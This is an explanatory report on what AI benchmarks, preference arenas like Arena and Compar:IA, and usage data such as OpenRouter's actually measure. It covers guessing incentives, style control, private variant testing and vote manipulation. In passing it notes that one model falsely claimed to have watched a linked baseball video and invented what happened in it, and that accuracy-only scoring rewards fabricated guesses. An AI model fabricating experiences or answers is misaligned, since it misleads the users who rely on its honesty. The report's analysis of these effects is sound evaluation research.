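GPT-5 drops from second place to joint last. The exact minutes are uncertain because most of the tasks are of similar length, but they fit METR's separate finding that GPT-5's code was of much lower quality than the Anthropic models' code.

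The study is stronger evidence against the scores than against the models. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would revise the work after a first review. The maintainers also had to judge old problems without their usual automatic checks. The newest model tested dates from September 2025, so the study doesn't show how large the gap is today.

In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried to build the maintainers' standards into the benchmark itself. More than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks for projects they look after, spending over 40 hours on each task. They listed the faults that would make them refuse a change, and a solution with any of these faults scores zero. One check requires any test a model writes for its own fix to fail on the original code, because otherwise the test proves nothing. The best model at launch in June 2026,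 Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8 percent on the full set and 13.4 percent on the 50 hardest tasks. Later models have done much better. But software and a language model apply the criteria, which the maintainers write in advance, so a FrontierCode score predicts a maintainer's verdict rather than recording one.

A maintainer's approval doesn't guarantee a change's quality either. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged changes by AI agents and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human changes in the same projects. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that 9 of 30 merged changes meant to speed up software brought no significant gain or slowed it down.

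Benchmarks outside programming have similar gaps. On AA-Briefcase, a model has to finish its report without asking anyone a question, which few employees would do on a project lasting several weeks. The Intelligence Index is mostly in English. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) points out that a fixed set of questions measures only the knowledge its designers thought to ask about. Giordano and Razniewski instead ask a model for everything it knows about a subject, then check each statement against Wikipedia and other web pages.

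### Price and speed

Neither index factors cost or speed into its ranking, though Artificial Analysis (2026) has published the average cost and time per task alongside its index since June 2026. FrontierCode reports each model at the effort setting where it scores best. At launch, GPT-5.5 scored less than half as much as Opus 4.8 on the hardest tasks, but used as little as a quarter of the tokens.

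To weigh a model's price against its accuracy, a buyer needs to know how much a failure costs. Suppose model X succeeds on 80 percent of tasks at $1 each, and model Y on 70 percent at $0.10 each. If a failure costs $2 to fix, the total cost per task is $1.40 for X and $0.70 for Y. If it costs $20, the totals are $5.00 for X and $6.10 for Y. The totals are equal when a failure costs $9, so a company sorting emails and a company preparing tax returns could look at the same scores and sensibly choose different models.

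### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this scoring encourages fabricated answers. A model with a 25 percent chance of being right earns 0.25 points on average if it answers and nothing if it responds "I don't know." Guessing scores better however small the chance, so if two models have the same knowledge, the one that guesses instead of abstaining will rank higher. Developers who train and select models for high scores will therefore tend to get models that guess.

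Penalizing errors changes the incentive to guess. If each wrong answer loses one point, the same guess earns 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 on average, so abstaining is better. More generally, with a chance p of being right and a penalty c, a guess earns p − c(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). A penalty of one point makes guessing worthwhile above 50 percent confidence, and three points above 75 percent. Kalai and colleagues proposed stating the required confidence in the instructions, so that a model can decide whether to answer. They wanted the main benchmarks to do this, because a few separate tests of honesty would do little while most of the scores developers compete on still reward guessing.

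The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how the model is used. A programmer who can test a suggested fix in seconds loses little by trying one with a 25 percent chance of working, and might be annoyed by a model that declined to suggest it. A patient asking about a drug dose has no comparable way to check the answer.

The Intelligence Index penalizes wrong guesses in AA-Omniscience but rewards guessing in HLE-Diamond, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam. AA-Omniscience contributes up to 10 points for accuracy and up to 5 for how often a model abstains, rather than answering wrongly, on the questions it doesn't get right. Suppose a model can answer half the questions correctly and has a 25 percent chance of guessing each of the others. If it abstains on the others, it gets 5 points for accuracy and all 5 for abstaining, or 10 in total. If it guesses on all of them, it gets 6.25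 for accuracy and none for abstaining. HLE-Diamond is worth another 10 points and gives a wrong answer the same zero as no answer, so guessing at the same odds there would gain the model 1.25 points.

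## What does a vote in a preference arena reward?

A preference arena has no answer key, so a model can win votes with anything voters like, whether or not it makes the answer more accurate. Researchers can work out some of what voters like because Arena and a similar French site have published samples of their votes with the answers.

### From a prompt to a rating

Suppose a visitor to Arena asks how to get red wine out of a wool rug. Two unnamed models answer side by side, one in three plain sentences and the other in a list with headings and bold warnings. The visitor can vote for either answer, declare a tie, mark both as bad or leave without voting. Arena reveals the models' names only after a vote. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) analyzed 128,317 of these comparisons. Voters picked a winner in about two thirds of them,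 declared a tie in 17 percent and rejected both answers in 15 percent.

Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model. *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by LMSYS, the research group behind the site at the time, describes the calculation. Each vote becomes a row of numbers, with 1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for all the others. A computer then finds the values, one for each model, that make the recorded results most probable.

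With only two models, the answer is easy to find by hand. If model A wins 60 of 100 decided votes against model B, its odds are 1.5 to 1, which puts it ln(1.5), or 0.405 units, ahead. This equals 70 points on Arena's scale. If B also wins 60 of 100 votes against model C, then A is 141 points above C, and the formula predicts that A would win 69 of 100 votes against C, even if nobody has compared the two directly. The prediction assumes that one scale fits everybody. It could easily be wrong if the people who compared A with B wanted jokes and the people who compared B with C wanted code.

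Arena lists a model only after it has received at least 1,000 votes. Next to each model's rank, it now shows the best and worst rank the model could have, given the margins of error. To find the best rank, it counts only the rivals whose whole range of plausible ratings lies above the model's own range.

Some votes now come from people who did not set out to compare models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site turns 10 percent of ordinary chats with a single model into comparisons, and these votes have counted toward the ratings since May 2026. The prompts are longer and harder, but the votes have two new biases. Voters favored the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term to its regression for each bias, so that a model's position on the screen no longer raises its rating.

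### Adjusting for style

Style control applies the same remedy to the look of an answer. LMSYS introduced it in August 2024, when people were asking why the small model GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. It adds terms for style to the logit formula:

P(A wins) = 1/(1 + exp(−(a − b + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + …)))

As before, a and b are the models' values. Each z is a difference between the two answers in length or in the number of headings, lists or bold phrases, and each g is the weight voters appear to give that difference. The regression estimates the weights and the models' values together.

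For length, LMSYS first computed z as (length of A − length of B)/(length of A + length of B). A gap of 20 tokens gives 0.33 when the answers are 40 and 20 tokens long, but only 0.02 when they are 520 and 500. LMSYS then rescaled each difference so that one unit is one standard deviation, a typical difference between two answers.

The weight on length was 0.249, and no other weight was above 0.031. Between two otherwise equal models, an answer one standard deviation longer would therefore win about 56 of 100 votes. If model A in the example above always wrote answers that much longer than B's, length would account for 0.249 of its 0.405 lead. The remaining 0.156 corresponds to 27 rating points, compared with 70 for the full lead. The regression can separate the effect of A's length from that of its other merits only because real models' answers vary in length, so A's answer is sometimes the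 shorter one.

With all four style terms in the formula, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMSYS warned that the adjustment might remove some of the effect of quality along with the effect of style. A model that explains its reasoning step by step writes longer answers and may also write better ones, and the regression would attribute some of that improvement to length.

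### How much accuracy counts

Style control has no term for whether an answer is right. To add one, Fradkin and colleagues had a language model, GLM 5.2, score the accuracy of every answer from 0 to 10. A score of 10 means every checkable claim is correct, and 6 or 7 allows a minor error or an unsupported claim. One answer scored 0 because the model that wrote it claimed to have watched a linked baseball video and made up the moment when a player came to bat.

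Their formula is a logit choice model with three options: the left answer, the right answer and neither. An answer's value depends on its accuracy, thirteen features of its style, the kind of prompt and the model that wrote it. The weights can differ between users, so the researchers estimate an average and a spread for each, which they can do without knowing who cast which vote. If users disagree strongly about tables, for example, other differences between two answers will affect the vote less when only one answer contains a table.

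The main estimates are for a user with average tastes who does not reject both answers:

| First answer compared with the second, all else equal | How often the first wins |
|---|---|
| Accuracy score of 10 against 7 | 57% |
| Accuracy score of 7 against 3 | 73% |
| One standard deviation longer | 60% |
| With a table against without | 54% |

Voters penalize bad answers heavily but distinguish much less between decent and perfect ones. Making an answer one standard deviation longer helps it more than raising its score from 7 to 10. The researchers measured length on a logarithmic scale, and judging by the spread of lengths in the sample, one standard deviation means an answer roughly three times as long.

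A 57 percent win rate corresponds to 50 rating points, more than the gap between first and 29th place in Arena in November 2026. A model that always scored 10 where its rivals scored 7 would rise many places in the ranking. Real models differ much less. Among the 20 models with the most answers, average accuracy ranged from 6.5 to 8.8, and differences between models explained only 9 percent of the variation in scores. Most of the variation was between answers from the same model.

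Accuracy also matters more to some users than to others. By the main estimate, 16 percent of users give it no weight, while a user at the 75th percentile gives it 1.6 times the average weight. The 16 percent figure depends on assuming that nobody prefers a less accurate answer. When Fradkin and colleagues dropped that assumption, the formula fitted the votes equally well and estimated that 10 percent of users mildly prefer inaccuracy. A version with three types of user fitted better than either, with 35 percent of users giving accuracy almost no weight and 17 percent giving it more than five times the average. The votes are good evidence that users differ a lot, but they don't reliably show what share of users ignore accuracy.

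A weight of zero on accuracy doesn't mean that a user doesn't care about it. Voters often can't tell whether an answer is accurate, even after reading it, and their votes then look the same as those of voters who don't care.

The accuracy scores are uncertain. Fradkin and colleagues had a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, rescore the answers in 1,400 comparisons. The two judges put an answer in the same group (low, middle or high) 81 percent of the time, but Opus agreed on only 46 percent of the answers GLM put in the middle group. When neither judge scored a pair as a tie, they agreed on the better answer 84 percent of the time. Random errors usually make a factor look less important than it is, so the real effect of accuracy may be larger than it appears in the table. Two language models can also make the same mistake, which comparing their scores would not reveal.

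Voluntary voting is harder to correct for. If people who love tables voted only when they saw one, the votes would make tables look more popular than they are. The researchers have to assume that the mix of tastes among voters is the same whichever answers appear. They also note that Arena's users choose to visit the site and may not resemble other people who use language models. The votes date from the summers of 2024 and 2025, before any of the current leading models existed. The thirteen style features do not include whether an answer agreed with the user.

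### Bold text and the French arena

Compar:IA, an arena the French government opened to the public in October 2024, offers a check from another country and language. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analyzed 137,293 French-language votes that picked a winner. They measured only the text on screen when the person voted.

Of the five kinds of formatting they counted, bold text had the strongest link with winning. When they looked at bold text alone, an answer with one standard deviation more of it had 27 percent better odds of winning. The figure fell to 19 percent when they controlled for the other formatting, and to 11 percent when they also controlled for length, vocabulary and sentence structure. It fell because long answers tend to have more bold text, headings and lists, so the regression splits the association among them. A varied vocabulary was separately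 linked with 17 percent better odds, and was almost unrelated to length.

Bold text mattered much less in longer conversations. Among the nearly nine in ten people who voted after a single exchange, bold text was associated with 30.1 percent better odds of winning, or about 57 wins in 100 between equal models. Among people who continued the conversation before voting, the figure was 7.4 percent, or about 52 wins in 100. The effect of vocabulary barely changed. Formatting may influence voters when they have little other evidence, then lose its influence once they have seen how each model handles a correction. But people chose whether to continue, so the two groups may have had different tasks or habits.

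### Is style a bias or part of quality?

If formatting misleads voters, removing its influence should bring an arena's ranking closer to other measures of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues tested this against the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses no votes. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. Across the 38 models in both, the raw French ranking had a correlation of 0.717 with Epoch's index. The correlation fell to 0.703 after they adjusted for formatting, and to 0.635 after they also adjusted for length and language. The drop from 0.717 to 0.703 is well within the margin of error, so adjusting for formatting may have made no difference, but there is no sign that it helped. The results for six narrower benchmarks were similar.

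One possible reason is that the stronger models also format more. A model's average use of bold text, lists and headings had a correlation of 0.60 with its raw rating, so adjusting for formatting would also remove some credit for real ability. However, the 38 models tested did not include GPT-5.3, which style control moved from 47th place to first on Compar:IA's public ranking in July 2026, or Mistral Medium, which it moved from second to 28th. Many people would find the adjusted order more believable, but only because they already expected GPT-5.3 to be better.

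A capability index can't settle the question anyway, because it doesn't measure how easy an answer is to read. Formatting can be useful in itself. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a review of 103 studies in which headings and emphasis helped people learn from teaching materials. In the answer about the wool rug, a bold warning against hot water might save the rug, while bold type on every third noun would be distracting. The regression counts both as bold text. To separate them, researchers would have to show voters the same content with and without formatting, then check what they understood.

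Until then, the better ranking depends on who or what will read the answers. A company whose software passes a model's output to another program gets nothing from headings and is probably better served by the style-controlled ranking, though one whose customers read the answers on their phones may reasonably prefer the raw ranking. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both.

There is more reason to distrust voters when the better-presented answer is not the more correct one. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a data analysis arena where people upload their own data and compare two complete reports. The arena collected 2,038 votes from 779 users. Reports with more figures and more tables won more often, even after adjustment for the model, running time and text length.

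Sun and colleagues then had three language models judge 500 of the same pairs. In 37 of them, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. The human voters chose the more correct report in 15 of these 37 cases (40.5 percent), while the three judges did so in 68 to 78 percent. Yet when voters gave reasons, they included "More accurate" 48.5 percent of the time. They may have believed it, since a well-made chart can make an analysis look careful. In one case, the judges preferred a report because it did not treat a statistically insignificant difference as proof that two groups were the same, a point that many users would miss.

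With only 37 cases, the result is compatible with voters choosing at random between correctness and good figures. The voters also decided which report was more correct, so the measure of correctness partly depended on the same people whose preferences were being tested. Still, they had an advantage over most Arena visitors, because they knew their own data and had a reason to want the right answer.

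### Voters who disagree with the ranking

An arena's rating describes the average voter, but many voters' tastes differ from the average. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 42 percent of users prefer answers without tables and 46 percent dislike emoji, although the average user mildly likes both. They also simulated users with the estimated mix of tastes choosing among ten models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best choice for the average user, but a different model was best for 53 percent of the simulated users.

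They also simulated a service that generates answers from all ten models and shows each user the answer that suits her best. Its answers beat Gemini's 65 percent of the time. A similar service that chose based on the prompt alone won only 54 percent of the time. The models chosen to suit the user averaged 63 on an old version of the Intelligence Index, against 70 for Gemini. A lower-scoring model can evidently be the better choice for a particular person, at least if her tastes stay the same from one prompt to the next. The data don't show whether they do, because Arena links few votes to the same voter.

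Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, found a more striking result in older Arena data that did identify voters. They ranked the models separately for each of 115 people who had voted at least 25 times. The rank correlation between a person's own Bradley–Terry ranking and the overall one averaged 0.04, which is close to zero. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the overall ranking is misleading for most users.

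Chance could produce much of this disagreement. These users entered an average of 59 prompts each, and there were 20 models, so a typical user saw each model about six times. A model that a user prefers 60 percent of the time still has a 46 percent chance of winning three or fewer of six votes. Even if all 115 people had identical tastes, their individual rankings would differ greatly.

The result also depends heavily on the formula. With Elo ratings, which start every model at 1,000 points and move it by at most 32 points per vote, the average correlation was 0.43. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that the Bradley–Terry model is more sensitive to personal taste, but it is also more sensitive to chance when there are few votes. The study shows one person's few dozen votes are a poor basis for a ranking. Fradkin and colleagues, who pooled far more votes, give better evidence that tastes really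 differ.

### Testing many versions and publishing one

Developers, like researchers, can see what wins votes. In April 2025, Meta announced that its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, had reached second place in the arena. The version on the site was an "experimental" one that Meta had adapted for chat, not the one people could download. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reported that style control moved the experimental version from second place to fifth. When the site tested the downloadable version, it came 32nd, below models already months old, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

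Style control therefore removed only a small part of the experimental version's advantage. It adjusts for length and a few kinds of formatting, but a developer can tune a model to please voters in many other ways, such as by giving it a warmer tone.

heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that Meta had labeled the model as experimental and that the site's rules did not specifically forbid customized versions. The site's operators replied that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customized the model for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025).

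In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, published later the same month, Singh and colleagues reported that Meta had tested 27 unnamed variants in the arena before releasing Llama 4, and that Google had tested 10 between January and March. A developer could see how each variant did and publish only the best score. Some of the authors work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the arena.

To see why this inflates a rating, suppose that a developer enters ten identical copies of one model with a true rating of 1,500. Each copy gets 1,000 decided votes against evenly matched opponents. By chance alone, the share of votes that a copy wins will vary around 50 percent with a standard deviation of

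√(0.5 × 0.5/1,000) = 0.0158, or 1.58 percentage points.

Near 50 percent, each percentage point is worth about 7 rating points, so the ratings vary with a standard deviation of 11 points. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the middle. The best copy will therefore score about 1.54 × 11 = 17 points too high, although it is no better than the other nine. The same steps give the average inflation for other cases:

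| Identical copies tested | After 1,000 votes each | After 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model in the arena. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models in between. In November 2026, a gain of 17 points would have moved the eighth-place model past the one in fifth.

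Arena replied that the two scores were within each other's margins of error. This is true, and chance differences of this kind are why it helps to be able to pick the higher score. Arena estimated that private testing adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. Singh and colleagues had reported much larger gains from a simulation, about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena objected that these gains depended on how much the simulated variants differed, which they had chosen arbitrarily.

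Much of this dispute comes from mixing luck with real differences. Suppose the true ratings of the ten variants have a standard deviation of 20 points. Chance raises the standard deviation of the measured ratings to about 23, and the best of the ten will score about 35 points above the average variant. About 27 of those points reflect a real advantage with voters, and 8 are luck. Arena argues that the real advantage is legitimate because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. In a statement reported by The Decoder, it called optimizing for people's preferences "a positive thing".

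That argument holds if voters reward what other users need. But given how voters weigh length and accuracy, the variant with the most votes may just be the one with the longest answers. A developer that entered only one model would also rank lower than an equally good rival that entered 27.

If Arena adds 1,000 new votes to the original 1,000, the inflation due to luck halves, and if it counts only the new votes, that inflation disappears.

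### Who gets the data

Private testing also gives developers a prompt from a real user with every comparison. A company that runs its own model sees all the prompts sent to it and can train on them. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4 percent of the arena's data and Google 19.2 percent, compared with 29.7 percent for 83 open-weight models combined. Arena showed some companies' models far more often than others'. A Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34 percent of comparisons in a single day, while the highest figure for the small company Reka was 3.3 percent. Arena reweights the votes, so appearing more often doesn't directly raise a model's rating, but it does give the company more data.

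Arena countered that open models made up 40.9 percent of the total and that its critics had left many of them out. But Singh and colleagues had counted another 8.9 percent for models whose developers publish more than the weights, which brings their total for open models to 38.6 percent, close to Arena's figure.

They also raised the share of arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 percent, and its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. A language model judges the answers on ArenaHard, so, as Arena objected, the experiment does not measure the gain in human votes. It does show that training on arena data can greatly improve results on similar prompts, but the same training helped little on other tests.

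### New rules and remaining weaknesses

Arena has since changed its rules but still allows private testing. Under *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena's policy as of April 30, 2026, a model tested anonymously gets only a preliminary score at release, until it has collected "enough" fresh votes. In its 2025 reply, Arena had promised a similar label only for developers that tested more than ten models at once, but it had specified 2,000 votes. A developer that wants a public score before release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the ranking until Arena can retest it.

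The April policy also let developers choose a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that can shape a model's tone and format. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the version in force by October, no longer mentions this. Developers may still test several variants before a release, and Arena still shares conversations with them to help them improve unreleased models. The new rules address swapped models and the luck involved in taking the best of many scores, but a developer with many variants can still select the one voters like best.

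A dishonest participant could also try to distort the votes themselves. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) simulated several kinds of manipulation on about 100,000 published Arena votes. Single methods raised a model by up to 15 or 20 places, and a combination raised one by up to 45. The weakness lies in the Bradley–Terry rating method, in which each model's rating depends on the results of all the others. It therefore affects any open arena that uses this method, even one run fairly.

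Fleisig and colleagues did not attack a live site, and they propose defenses against each method. Their simulations added as many as 10,000 dishonest votes, a tenth of the total. A tenth of the 9.2 million votes behind Arena's text ranking in November 2026 would be about 920,000, although the ranking of a new model with only a few thousand votes would probably be much easier to change.

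## What does usage share count, and whose choices are in it?

Voting on Arena is free, but developers usually pay to use a model. Some commentators therefore trust usage more than votes as a record of what people want. Selland (2026), in *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?*, describes OpenRouter's token counts as a glimpse of "genuine revealed preference at scale". About 80 percent of the tokens went to models priced under $1 per million input tokens, and 3.3 percent went to models priced at $5 or more.

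Buyers could easily be spending more in total on the expensive models than on the cheap ones, so those figures don't necessarily show that few buyers want the expensive models. If the cheap models cost $0.15 per million tokens on average, then out of every 100 million tokens, the 80 million on cheap models cost $12 and the 3.3 million on expensive ones cost at least $16.50.

### Tokens, requests and dollars

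OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens and 209 billion requests between December 2025 and November 2026. A request is one call to a model, which might be a person's question or a single step in an agent's work. OpenRouter sorts this traffic by API key, the code that a customer's software sends to identify itself, and labels each key by how it behaves. These are the shares for November 2026:

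| Unit | Agentic keys | All other keys |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 79% | 21% |
| Spending | 54% | 46% |
| Requests | 21% | 79% |

Open-weight models also have a much larger share of tokens than of spending. Their share of tokens rose from 31 percent in the week of December 1, 2025, to 73 percent in the week of November 9, but closed models still accounted for nearly three quarters of spending. These figures imply that customers paid roughly eight times as much per token for closed models. A journalist could truthfully report either that most use had moved to open-weight models or that customers still spent most of their money on closed ones.

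Agents use so many tokens mainly because the software resends the model the whole history of the task at every step, including the instructions, the files and the results of earlier steps. In October, an average agentic request contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a key that OpenRouter classed as human. Input made up 99 percent of agentic tokens.

Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each step adds 2,000 more. Because it rereads the whole history at every step, it reads 1.47 million tokens over 30 steps, although the history is only 78,000 tokens long by the last one. A less efficient model that needs 60 steps for the same job reads 4.74 million, so the job adds more than three times as much to its total in a token ranking.

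Caching, which means storing the results of processing earlier text, makes this rereading cheap. OpenRouter's *Cache is Crucial* (2026) puts cached input at just under 90 percent of agentic tokens in September, and works out the cost of a million typical agentic tokens at the prices for Claude Sonnet 5:

| Kind of token | Number | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 870,000 | $0.20 | $0.17 |
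| New input | 120,000 | $2.00 | $0.24 |
| Output | 10,000 | $10.00 | $0.10 |

The total cost is about $0.51, compared with $2.08 if nothing came from the cache. The model's output is 1 percent of the tokens but about a fifth of the cost.

Agents have also become cheaper to run. In early January, a million tokens cost more on agentic keys than on human keys ($1.00 against $0.82), but by mid-November they cost less ($0.12 against $0.41). At those November prices, a typical agentic request costs about one cent, seven times the cost of a typical human request, for about 25 times as many tokens.

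With differences this large, three models can each lead on a different unit. Here is an invented week in which model A runs coding agents at a low price, model B does harder jobs at a high price, and model C answers short questions in a chat app:

| | Requests | Tokens per request | Total tokens | Price per million tokens | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 million | 90,000 | 90 billion | $0.10 | $9,000 |
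| Model B | 0.4 million | 50,000 | 20 billion | $1.50 | $30,000 |
| Model C | 5 million | 3,000 | 15 billion | $0.40 | $6,000 |

Model A has 72 percent of the tokens, model B has 67 percent of the spending, and model C has 78 percent of the requests. Ranking the models by number of users could give yet another order, since one company might run all of model A's jobs.

Spending is usually the most informative of these units about what users value, because a customer who pays more per token presumably expects something in return. But spending is biased too, because a price increase can raise it even when users value the model no more than before. If a developer doubles its price and loses a quarter of its volume, spending on its model rises by half.

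In its notes to the rankings from late October, OpenRouter warns that they do not measure users, spending, accuracy or reasoning ability. Models also differ in how much they write and how they divide text into tokens, so the same job can produce different token counts. The rankings leave out requests that customers keep private.

Counting usage in a different unit doesn't always change which company leads. DeepSeek led OpenRouter's late-October rankings by both tokens and requests, with 26.5 percent of requests, compared with 18.5 percent for OpenAI and 5.5 percent for Anthropic. But its share of spending was probably no more than about a quarter, the share that all open-weight models, including DeepSeek's, took together.

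### How OpenRouter tells agents from people

Each month, OpenRouter scores every API key from 0 to 1 on seven weighted signals, including how often the key calls tools, how quickly its requests follow one another and how many turns its conversations have. It labels keys that score 0.5 or more as agentic, keys below 0.25 as human, and the rest as mixed. In October, agentic keys averaged 112 turns per conversation and used a tool in 80 percent of requests, with a median gap of 8.5 seconds between requests. Human keys averaged 6 turns and used a tool in 1 percent of requests, with a median gap of 47 seconds.

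The labels describe behavior, and OpenRouter points out that a person could be closely supervising a key labeled agentic. A developer who chats and runs agents through the same key gets one label for both.

Payment data suggest that such supervision is common. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, can see when its business customers use AI. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that Sundays accounted for 6.3 percent of businesses' weekly token use in the third quarter of 2026, down from 9.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025. If agents worked around the clock, about 14 percent of use would fall on Sundays. Sundays accounted for 6.5 percent of card transactions, so AI use now follows the working week almost exactly. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use.

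This is compatible with OpenRouter's 79 percent, even allowing for the different customers. A programmer might start an agent on a weekday, let it make several hundred requests, and leave it off all weekend. OpenRouter would probably class her key as agentic, but she still sees the finished work and can change models if it is bad. Agentic use can therefore reflect a person's judgment of the result, even though nobody reads most of the tokens.

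### Whose choices each source counts

OpenRouter's customers can switch among hundreds of models with little work, so their choices come closer than most users' to showing what they think of the models. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) found in *State of AI*, a study by OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, that capable new open-weight models could gain substantial use within weeks. They took this as a sign that switching was easy.

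But these customers are an unusual group. In that study, 47 percent of tokens came from accounts billed in the United States and 9 percent from accounts billed in Singapore, and 83 percent of tokens were in English. Roleplay and storytelling made up more than half of the use of open-weight models, so the popularity of those models at the time was little evidence of how well they handled office work.

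OpenRouter's count also leaves out most of the market. For example, it excludes a bank's usage under a direct contract with Anthropic and questions typed into the ChatGPT app. OpenRouter's chief operating officer, Chris Clark, estimated in August 2026 that it handled about 1 percent of the world's language model use, according to 凤凰网's *AI开始替人类调用AI！token用量已是人类5.2倍* (2026).

By a rough calculation, OpenRouter's share of spending also appears small. At November's average prices, the 182 trillion tokens in the week of November 9 would cost about $33 million, or $1.7 billion a year at that rate. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) puts companies' spending on AI deployment at $177 billion for the year, about a hundred times as much. The comparison is loose, partly because OpenRouter's customers include hobbyists.

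The missing 99 percent may well differ from the usage OpenRouter records. A company that tries ten models on OpenRouter, settles on Claude and then runs it at large scale has good reason to negotiate a discount with Anthropic and leave. If it does, its use of Claude disappears from the ranking just when it is most committed to the model. Open-weight models have many competing hosts, which gives their users more reason to stay on a marketplace. Both effects would make open-weight models look more popular on OpenRouter than they are elsewhere.

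The shift toward open-weight models also appears on a second marketplace, Vercel's AI Gateway. Kitson (2026) reports in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* that these models processed 56 percent of the gateway's tokens in August. The shift is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to OpenRouter's customers. But Vercel, like OpenRouter, serves developers who want access to many models, so we can't learn much from its data about companies with direct contracts.

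Other sources cover some of the people OpenRouter misses. OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* and Anthropic's Economic Index each study conversations with its own company's models. Ramp tracks business payments, and the analytics firm Similarweb estimates visits to chatbots' websites.

| Source | Whose use it covers | What it counts | Owner's commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | Developers who buy through its marketplace | Tokens, requests, spending | Sells access to competing models |
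| OpenAI's study | People with consumer ChatGPT accounts | Messages | Sells ChatGPT |
| Anthropic Economic Index | Customers of Claude | Conversations and automated requests | Sells Claude |
| Ramp | US businesses that use Ramp | Businesses that pay, and how much | Sells AI spending software and a model router |
| Similarweb | Visitors to chatbot websites | Visits | Sells traffic data |

The owners of usage data have interests that give them a reason to publish some numbers and not others, though these interests don't make the numbers false. OpenRouter benefits if developers believe they should keep several models available. The payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter in August 2026, at a price that news organizations put at $7.5 billion to more than $8 billion (Dina, 2026, *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter, reportedly $7.5bn+*). Menlo Ventures is an investor in Anthropic.

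According to OpenAI's September 2025 study, about 700 million people were using ChatGPT each week by that July. More than 70 percent of their messages were unrelated to work, and only about 4 percent concerned programming. In Anthropic's index, also from September 2025, computing and mathematical tasks made up 36 percent of conversations in the Claude app. Both sets of figures predate the growth of agents in 2026. More importantly, neither source can show which company's models people prefer, because each covers only one company's models. They do show what people do with a chatbot once they have chosen one.

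Ramp's data do cover rival suppliers. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 44.8 percent of the businesses in its index paid Anthropic in October 2026, 40.6 percent paid OpenAI and 6.3 percent paid SpaceXAI. According to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026), the index covers more than 85,000 US businesses and counts any payment during the month as adoption. A firm that buys one subscription for one employee therefore counts as much as a firm that spends millions.

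Kharazian found that 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of the revenue going to OpenAI and Anthropic. The median firm in the top 1 percent of spenders pays $10,200 per employee per month for AI, about 625 times the $16.32 paid by the median firm overall. Many of the top spenders are venture-backed technology and finance companies. Engineering teams account for 72 percent of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department. A ranking by business spending would therefore mostly reflect what programmers at these companies use, rather than the questions people ask at home, which would dominate a ranking by ChatGPT messages.

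Web traffic covers the general public better, but the figures can be hard to compare. In September 2026, *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026) reported that visits to Claude had risen by 540 percent. *The big winners and losers in U.S. website traffic* (Jarboe, 2026) reported that ChatGPT's US traffic had grown by 48 percent in a year. A site with slower percentage growth can still gain more visits if it started with more. Growth of 540 percent from 100 million visits adds 540 million, while growth of 48 percent from 5 billion adds 2.4 billion. Website visits also exclude the use of Claude through other companies' software, and Rijo notes that selling this access brings in about 45 percent of Anthropic's revenue.

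Shares of web traffic also depend on which visitors an analyst looks at. *Which AI chatbot does each industry depend on?* (locaihost_data, 2026) used Similarweb's data on 2,429 large websites. It found that ChatGPT sent 83.5 percent of the visitors that a typical university site received from AI chatbots. On news sites, its share was 39.6 percent.

### What else moves usage

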